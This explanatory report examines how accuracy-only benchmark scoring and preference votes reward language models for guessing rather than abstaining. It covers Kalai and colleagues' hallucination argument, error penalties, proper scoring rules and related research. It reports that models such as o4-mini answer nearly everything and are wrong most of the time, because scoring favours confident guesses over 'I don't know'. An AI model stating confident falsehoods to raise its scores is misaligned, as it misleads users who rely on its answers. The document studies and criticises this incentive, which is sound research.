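# Penalties for abstention and hedging in preference votes and benchmark scoring

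## What abstaining and hedging are, and how replies get scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, picking each word by probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts, such as who won a prize or when a law took effect. When the model has not learned a fact, it can guess in the same confident tone as its other answers, guess with a warning, or reply "I don't know".

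Researchers score language models in two main ways. They ask questions with known answers and count the correct replies, or they show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce confident falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty. Preference votes may also reward guessing, because a voter who does not know the answer may choose the reply that sounds more confident.

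### Abstention, hedging and hallucination

Abstention, in the narrow sense, is a reply that gives no answer because the model is unsure. It differs from a safety refusal, in which the model declines a request on safety or policy grounds whether or not it could have answered. Much of the research calls both abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and counts both expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built largely around unanswerable questions, uses a grading prompt that also counts high uncertainty and pointing out flaws in the question. Abstention rates from two studies may therefore measure different things. The narrow sense is the one that matters for scoring, because the question is what a model should do when it has a guess but doubts it.

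A request for clarification ("Which Obama do you mean?") also leaves the question unanswered, but the reason is that the question is ambiguous, which the user can fix. Graders still tend to count such requests as abstentions.

An abstention also doesn't prove that the model lacked the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were asked again about questions where they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. They got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper concludes that the abstentions came from a bias rather than an inability, which seems a little strong. Models that knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would also score about 66%, so many of the abstentions may have been warranted.

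A hedge is wording that gives an answer but marks it as uncertain, such as "I think it is X, but I am not sure." Unlike an abstention, it contains a claim that can turn out right or wrong. Wen and colleagues use "partial abstention" for a reply in which a model first says that it cannot answer and then supposes what the answer might be. This report counts such a reply as a hedge because it names an answer. The opposite of a hedge is a strengthener, such as "I am sure that". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use both, and its findings suggest that a hedge is an unreliable measure of uncertainty. People use and understand the word "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher rank.

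Chatbots have often hedged too little. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to any fluent content that is unsupported, incorrect or inconsistent, and reserves "confabulation"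 for arbitrary answers that a model gives without supporting knowledge. On the stricter definition, a hedged falsehood is an error but not a hallucination. Published figures seldom separate the two. OpenAI's post, for example, equates a model's error rate with its hallucination rate, though an error rate can include hedged mistakes.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets one question in ten right and states 10% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, which can happen even when it answers most questions correctly.

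Calibration doesn't measure hallucination either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two extreme cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument. A model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly and reports 0% confidence has the largest calibration error possible.

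### Benchmarks, votes and SimpleQA

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. Most benchmarks compare each reply with a reference answer or run it through a fixed check. The most common rule is accuracy-only scoring, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or their average across several. A reader who sees only one percentage per model cannot tell how many of the remaining replies were wrong and how many were blank.

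A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two replies to the same prompt. The best-known collector of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a free public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had by then collected more than 3 million votes. Voters get no instructions on what makes a reply better. Chiang and colleagues ask only for a comparison because they thought it too difficult to hold so many people to a common grading standard.

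SimpleQA is the benchmark that comes up most in the dispute over guessing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The team built it at OpenAI from 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One annotator wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if their answers matched. After checking 1,000 questions further, the team estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty.

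The annotators also had to make the questions hard. Each annotator saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore high by design and do not show how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether results on one-line answers apply to long replies full of facts.

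SimpleQA differs in using three grades. "Correct" means the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Incorrect" means some part of the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if that part is hedged. "Not attempted" means the reply neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, so this grade covers requests for more context as well as abstention in the narrow sense. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, the grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) puts "does not know", refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim under one label.

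### Five replies to one question

Wei and colleagues illustrate their grades by asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a plausible wrong answer is Virgil van Dijk, another Dutch player.

| Reply | Accuracy-only scoring | SimpleQA's three grades | Preference vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst." | 1 | correct | open |
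| "Virgil van Dijk." | 0 | incorrect | open |
| "I think it was Wout Weghorst, but I am not sure." | 1 | correct | open |
| "I think it was Virgil van Dijk, but I am not sure." | 0 | incorrect | open |
| "I don't know." | 0 | not attempted | open |

Accuracy-only scoring gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that appropriately express uncertainty, but a hedged reply that names the right answer can still get full marks. SimpleQA's grading instructions, for example, explicitly permit hedging. A wrong answer gets no credit whether or not it is hedged, so hedging doesn't change the score under this kind of grading.

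Wording can change the grade in borderline cases. A model asked to name Barack Obama's children is graded "incorrect" if it replies only "Malia", but "not attempted" if it also says it is not sure about the other child. A reply that lists several possible pairs of names is "incorrect", even if one of the pairs is right.

Results from two small OpenAI models from 2024 show what the third grade, "not attempted", adds. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and o1-mini 8.1%, so GPT-4o-mini ranks narrowly ahead on accuracy alone. But GPT-4o-mini answered almost everything and was wrong on 90.5% of all questions. The grader marked 63.4% of o1-mini's replies as wrong and 28.5% as not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that o1-mini, which spends longer on a question before replying, may use that time to recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

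Every cell in the vote column reads "open" because no rule determines the outcome. The vote depends on the competing reply and on the voter, who may know the answer, look it up, or judge by tone. A voter who sees "Virgil van Dijk" next to "I don't know" could vote for the honest reply, vote for the one that attempted an answer, or press "both are bad". Only experiments with people can show which of these is most common.

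### How scores reach the models

Votes and similar comparisons can enter training directly, by way of a reward model. This is a model that developers train on preference data to score replies, and whose scores they then use to train other models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for such models, describes the output as a single number that tracks some aspects of a text's quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. In the first step, developers collect pairs of replies in which a person preferred one, and adjust the reward model so as to make this quantity small:

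loss = −log σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the other reply)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.13 when the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. In the second step, developers train the language model to produce replies that score highly, while keeping it close to the version they started from. The formula has no term for truth, so if people reliably prefer confident wording, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and the language model will learn to produce it.

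A model judge is a language model that grades or compares replies in an evaluation. A reward model also rates text, but its scores are used in training rather than in a test result. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, presents judges such as GPT-4 as an affordable approximation to human preferences. SimpleQA's grader is also a judge, but its task is easier because it compares a short reply with a known answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades, though they ran no formal study. Judges are less dependable on longer replies, and Kalai and colleagues point out in *Nature* that they sometimes pass incorrect ones, even in mathematics.

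Benchmark scores can also shape models without serving as a training signal. Developers try different data, architectures and training methods and keep what raises the scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores are in effect a target throughout development. A change that makes a model abstain instead of guessing doesn't raise its accuracy, even if every guess would have been wrong, and lowers it if any would have been right.

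There are two claims to examine. The first is that common ways of scoring replies, whether by rule, voter or judge, disfavour expressed uncertainty. This may be true for abstentions but not hedges, or for benchmarks but not votes. The second is that such scoring makes models hallucinate. That is a causal claim about how developers build models, and it can be false even if the first is true. A model may produce falsehoods because of how it learned to predict text, before anyone scored its answers. OpenAI concedes in its own post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and blames them for the persistence of the problem. Developers can also train against the incentive. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A company that trained and selected its models by that ranking could publish accuracy scores without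 letting them determine how often its models guess.

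## Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Suppose a model's candidate answer has probability p of being right. Under accuracy-only scoring, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above 0. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guessed would score about 10 points and state about 3,640 false birthdays, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

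Multiple-choice tests reward guessing much more. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that on MMLU, a widely used benchmark with four options per question, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average and an abstention earns 0. When the model has to write its own answer, Ravikumar adds, guessing is strictly better only if the model has some signal above noise. Random text won't pass a programming test, so a blind guess scores the same as an abstention.

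### The proof and its assumptions

Kalai and colleagues give the general form of the argument in *Nature*, as Observation 1. Each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A grader gives every response either 1 or 0, with 0 for all abstentions and 1 for at least one other response. The model is given the possible responses, which of them count as abstentions, and, according to the Kalai and colleagues preprint, the fact that grading is right-or-wrong. It isn't told which response earns the point and can only assign probabilities. Observation 1 is that, whatever those probabilities are, an abstention is never among the responses with the highest expected score.

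The expected score of a response is the probability that the grader gives it a 1. At least one response always earns a 1, so these probabilities add up to at least 1 over the finite set of responses, and at least one of them must be positive. Abstentions always earn 0, so the response with that positive probability is not an abstention, and it has a higher expected score than every abstention.

If a question has n possible answers, guessing the most likely one scores at least 1/n of a point more on average than answering "I don't know." With four options, the gain is at least a quarter of a point, but with a million possible answers it is close to zero unless the model has some idea which are more likely.

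Kalai and colleagues call the proof of Observation 1 trivial, but its assumptions limit what it shows. The observation doesn't apply to a test that accepts "I don't know" as the right answer, such as the Bias Benchmark for QA, which they mention. One question in that benchmark is whether a Christian or a Muslim seen running from an explosion planted the bomb. The proof also considers only the test score, so it ignores any harm a false answer might do. It shows which response maximises a model's score, but whether real models choose that response depends on how developers train and select them.

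### Charging for errors

The simplest way to change the incentive is to deduct L points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has the expected score

p − L(1 − p)

An abstention still earns 0, so answering pays when p is greater than L(1 − p). Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, and so the confidence threshold is

t = L/(1 + L)

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
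|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.00 |

The first row is accuracy-only scoring and the second is net score. Rearranging the formula gives L = t/(1 − t), the penalty that produces a chosen threshold t. The preprint gives this formula correctly but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The correct value is 3, which the *Nature* version uses.

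A small penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to discourage guessing on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so on average it outscores "I don't know" unless the penalty L is at least 1/3. With two options, L has to be at least 1.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake does. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false statement about a lift's weight limit. They consider the 50% threshold of net score better than the usual 0%, but not right for every use.

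Graders can also leave wrong answers at 0 and pay t points for an abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is the error penalty on a different scale. Subtract t from each of the three scores (1, t and 0) and divide by 1 − t, and they become 1, 0 and −L. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use another version, which pays 1 − t for a correct answer and deducts t for a wrong one. At a threshold of 0.75 the three versions look like this:

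| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Abstention reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

All three versions rank models in the same order on the same questions, but their scores are easy to misread. A model that always abstains scores 0 in the first and third versions but 0.75 in the second, which rewards abstention, so a model that averages 0.70 in the second version does worse than one that answers nothing.

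### Two OpenAI models, rescored

SimpleQA results in OpenAI's post show how much the choice of score can matter. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

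OpenAI did not report the following scores, which are calculated from those published percentages. If each wrong answer loses L points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher when L is above 2/49, or about 0.04.

| Error penalty L | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Abstaining on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
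| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −13.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, the break-even point would reflect 51 extra guesses, of which about 4% were right. They are different models, so this only illustrates the gap, but no sensible user would want guesses like those presented as facts.

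Kalai and colleagues compared a similar pair of models again for *Nature*. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini's lead in accuracy is larger than before, but a penalty of about 0.08 per wrong answer is still enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

At L = 1 both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them. Only 22 of gpt-5-thinking-mini's 48 answers were right, or 46%, which is below the 50% threshold. The model answered too often for that penalty, at least on SimpleQA, which is hard by design. OpenAI's published percentages don't show how it would have behaved if it had known about the penalty.

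Even a system built to decide when to abstain can score lower than one that never answers. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide whether to show or withhold the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. On one set of trivia questions, the component showed more answers than a simpler confidence filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. On a second set, NQ-Open, it did better than the filter but still scored lower than abstaining on every question.

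### Chow's rule and negative marking

The threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections (where the machine declines to classify the input) and correct recognitions to find the best system. The usual form of the rule comes from Chow (1970). The penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the solution, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is no more than 1 − c.

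This is the same rule with t = 1 − c. A rejection cost of 0.25 corresponds to a threshold of 0.75 and an error penalty of 3. Accuracy-only scoring is the case c = 1, in which declining to answer is penalized as much as a wrong answer.

Chow's rule assumes that the machine knows the true probabilities. An overconfident model can apply the correct threshold and still answer too often. Someone also has to choose the cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes this as difficult in some applications, for instance when errors and rejections have costs in different units. One alternative is to set a maximum error rate among the answers and maximise coverage. Another is to set a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate. The paper proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy: answer the questions with the lowest expected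 cost of error and reject those above a cut-off. People who disagree about L can therefore still agree on which questions a model should answer first.

Some exams also deduct marks for wrong answers, a practice called negative marking. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. VoxEU, an economics site, adds university entrance examinations in Turkey and Finland. Exam instructions usually state the penalty, whereas the instructions given to models in most earlier benchmarks with penalties did not.

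Economists have studied whether negative marking disadvantages cautious candidates, mostly by comparing women with men. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave people practice questions from SAT II subject tests and varied the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question, as expected when guessing cannot lower a score. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men. The journal version reports that the women and men did not differ in knowledge or confidence, and that attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

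Rewarding blanks instead of penalising errors doesn't seem to solve this. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which half of the questions gave a point for an omitted answer. Female participants left more of those questions blank than male participants, which lowered their scores and rankings.

Results from university courses are mixed. Riukula (2023), in *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, found that women on a Finnish economics course omitted more questions and lost points as a result. But when Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which exam questions carried a penalty, women did better than men on both parts, especially the part with penalties. Risk aversion is also disputed as an explanation, since Ozer, Krishna and Akyol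 (2025) found no significant difference in it between the sexes.

At L = 1, a candidate who is 70% sure of an answer but leaves the question blank gives up 0.4 of a point on average. A language model trained to abstain too readily would lose points in the same way, so a penalised score measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge.

### Scoring a hedge

Three-way grading ignores hedges. At L = 3, the reply "I think it was Virgil van Dijk, but I am not sure" loses 3 points if the name is wrong, the same as a flat assertion. A model that is 60% sure of a name therefore scores better on average by withholding it, though many users would rather have the name with a warning. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that the scheme is deliberately simple and that evaluations should ideally handle phrases such as "I would guess".

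Hedging phrases are hard to score because they have no fixed meaning. A grader can score the model's confidence if the model states it as a number instead. The grader then needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the model reports what it really believes.

The Brier score is one. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Take a model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right:

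| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest expected score. This holds for any belief p and any stated probability q, because the expected score works out as

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

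The model controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p. The grader must square the difference because, with the plain difference, the model in the example would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so it would do best to exaggerate.

Threshold scores are a coarser version of the same thing. A grader could treat any stated probability above t as an answer and any lower one as an abstention. Misstating its confidence would then not improve a model's score, but many misstatements would score as well as the true probability. At t = 0.5, a model that is 70% sure gets the same score whether it states 70% or 99%.

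Using every threshold from 0 to 1 removes the ties. In the version that Terven and colleagues use, an answer scores y − t, where y is the outcome. A stated probability q counts as an answer at every threshold below q, so the average over all thresholds is

qy − q²/2 = (y − Brier score)/2

For a given answer, then, improving the Brier score is the same as improving the average score over all the thresholds. Some researchers have built training rewards on the Brier score.

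### A calibrated model that knows little

The extra y in that formula matters when models differ in how much they know. Consider three invented models, all perfectly calibrated. One is 10% sure of every answer and gets 10% right. Another is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% right. The last is certain of a tenth of its answers, all correct, and gives the rest, all wrong, a probability of 0%. The table shows average scores per question if each model answers only when that pays, except that at L = 0 it always answers:

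| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% sure of everything | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 70% sure of everything | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Certain of a tenth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The Brier score ranks the most accurate model last. An honest model's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is low when p is near 0 or 1, so a model that is almost always wrong can score well by reporting near-zero confidence. Terven and colleagues point out that the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is useful for checking whether a model's confidence can be trusted, but it is a poor way to rank models by knowledge. The average over thresholds ranks the 70% model first because it also counts right answers.

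A single threshold can also mislead. At L = 3, the 70% model abstains on every question and ties with the model that knows least. The tie is correct if a mistake is three times as bad as a right answer is good, but the scores don't show the large difference in knowledge between the two models.

In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues argue that abstaining at the right times can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to every question in the language, while one with some Māori has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If the second model answers everything and gets 30% right, it scores −0.40 per question at a penalty of L = 1, below the 0 of the model that always abstains. With any penalty under 3/7, or about 0.43, it would score higher than that model. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, since it can come from a model that never answers or from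 one whose errors cancel out its right answers. Ravikumar proposes reporting abstention rates and calibration alongside the score, which would let readers tell the two apart.

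## The argument that accuracy scoring keeps models hallucinating

A scoring rule can favour guessing without making any model guess more often. To get from scores to models, Kalai and colleagues rely on three premises:

1. Pretraining, the first stage of training, leaves a model prone to errors even if every text it learns from is true.
2. The most influential benchmarks give no credit for abstention.
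3. Developers train and select models for high scores on those benchmarks.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into a chatbot, could teach the model to say "I don't know" but leaves it guessing instead. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention never has the best expected score (Observation 1), which connects the scoring to the guessing.

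Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech posted the preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. OpenAI has a commercial interest in an argument that puts much of the blame for chatbots' errors on benchmarks. Anyone can check the theorems, but the choice of which benchmarks count as influential is a judgement and deserves more suspicion.

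The preprint was titled as an explanation of why language models hallucinate. The *Nature* title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, makes a narrower claim about evaluation. The journal version also corrects the penalty for a 75% threshold, compares GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, and adds an experiment on how stating the penalty in the question affects four models. The preprint's only experiments were a few sample prompts. Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, called it "entirely theoretical".

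### Premise 1: pretraining leaves errors

In pretraining, a model learns how often different strings of text occur in a large collection. The result is called a base model. A base model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or, if all its training text were true, by repeating that text word for word. But neither model would achieve the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the text.

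Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with an easier task that they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a string and has to decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test strings are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can do this job. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 connects the mistakes a model makes as a classifier with the errors it makes as a writer:

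err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model's reply to a prompt is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid strings that the model misclassifies. Guessing at random gives 1/2.
- max|V_c| / min|E_c| is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
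- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the replies that the model accepts as valid. δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof is short if we leave out the prompts. The classifier errs when it rejects a valid string or accepts an error, and each kind of string makes up half of the test. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore the probability that the classifier rejects a training text plus the fraction of all possible errors that it accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates accepted errors with a total probability of at least that fraction. It also generates rejected strings with a total probability within δ of their probability in the training distribution. Some of these rejected strings are errors, and the rest are valid strings with a probability of at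 most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total. Together, these bounds give 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the theorem.

For example, a question asking for the day and month of someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can't distinguish the true date from a false one, so it misclassifies about half of the strings. If "I don't know" is also rare in the training distribution, a calibrated base model asked about such people will be wrong almost every time.

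The argument needs δ to be small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) that the model gives the training text. If the model gives its accepted replies too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the steepness of the loss with respect to this factor, so δ is near zero for a model that has reached a minimum and is flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less well calibrated after it.

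A base model can therefore avoid errors only by being miscalibrated. A model that always replies "I don't know" is an extreme example, since that reply is far less common in the training text.

### Facts that appear once

A second theorem in the preprint estimates the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The estimate depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. Suppose a training set consists of ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. The singleton rate is then 20%.

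The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If you draw items at random and 20% of your draws are items you have seen only once, roughly 20% of further draws will be items you have never seen. A calibrated base model writes about unfamiliar people about as often as they occur in the wider distribution, and it has to guess their birthdays. Its errors are mainly about people it never saw, and it may remember the singletons perfectly well.

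For N training examples, a singleton rate sr, and a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by writing that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact bound is slightly lower, and much lower for small collections. The following values assume a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration:

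| Training examples (N) | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The theorem also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow. Facts seen once therefore explain an error rate of about 20% in this example, but not a model that gets half of the birthdays wrong.

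### What the theorems leave out

The singleton result assumes that each answer is random, unrelated to every other answer, and written in only one way. Many falsehoods don't fit these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) and conceded there that their analysis gives no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles. Published works tend to appear in training data more than once, so a base model has more evidence to learn from. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and they need another explanation.

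Poor models are a source of error separate from rare facts. The preprint's example is a trigram model, an old kind that predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and will be wrong at least half of the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before replying, spelled the word out and found one.

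Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to anything else, would never hallucinate. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models can repeat, and some prompts differ a lot from anything in training. Their framework counts a long reply as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten, and it can't handle questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out.

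### Miao and Kearns's test

Miao and Kearns tested the earlier version of the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), and *PNAS* published their results in February 2026. In that version, the hallucination rate is at least the "monofact rate" (their term for the share of facts that appear exactly once) minus miscalibration, apart from small correction terms.

Miao and Kearns started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were lists of six items from a film database: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated each true fact a random number of times, drawing the number from a heavy-tailed distribution whose shape they could adjust to vary the monofact rate. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own, which the researchers compared with the full set of true facts.

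As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%, so a monofact rate of 20% went with a hallucination rate of about 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate and lowered the bound. The rule that a 20% monofact rate means a 20% hallucination rate therefore depends heavily on good calibration.

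Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by giving some training examples extra weight. This made the models overconfident about the facts in those examples but left the monofact rate unchanged. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations.

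This is good evidence for the direction of the relationship, but it comes from small models and facts that the researchers arranged themselves. *PNAS* lists the paper's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the evidence as a series of simulations. Checking the theorem on a commercial model would be harder because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, the probability of unseen facts and the miscalibration both have to be estimated indirectly.

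### Premise 2: influential benchmarks give abstention no credit

Kalai and colleagues support this premise with a survey of ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM Capabilities and the AI company Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several benchmarks, and three appear on both. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Leaderboard | How it scores a reply | Credit for "I don't know" |
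|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | multiple choice | none |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM and Open LLM | multiple choice | none |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | program checks whether the reply followed instructions | none |
| WildBench | HELM | model judge, 1 to 10 | partial |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | match with the reference answer | none |
| BBH | Open LLM | multiple choice or exact match | none |
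| MATH (hardest level) | Open LLM | match with the reference answer | none |
| MuSR | Open LLM | multiple choice | none |
| SWE-bench | its own | code passes tests | none |
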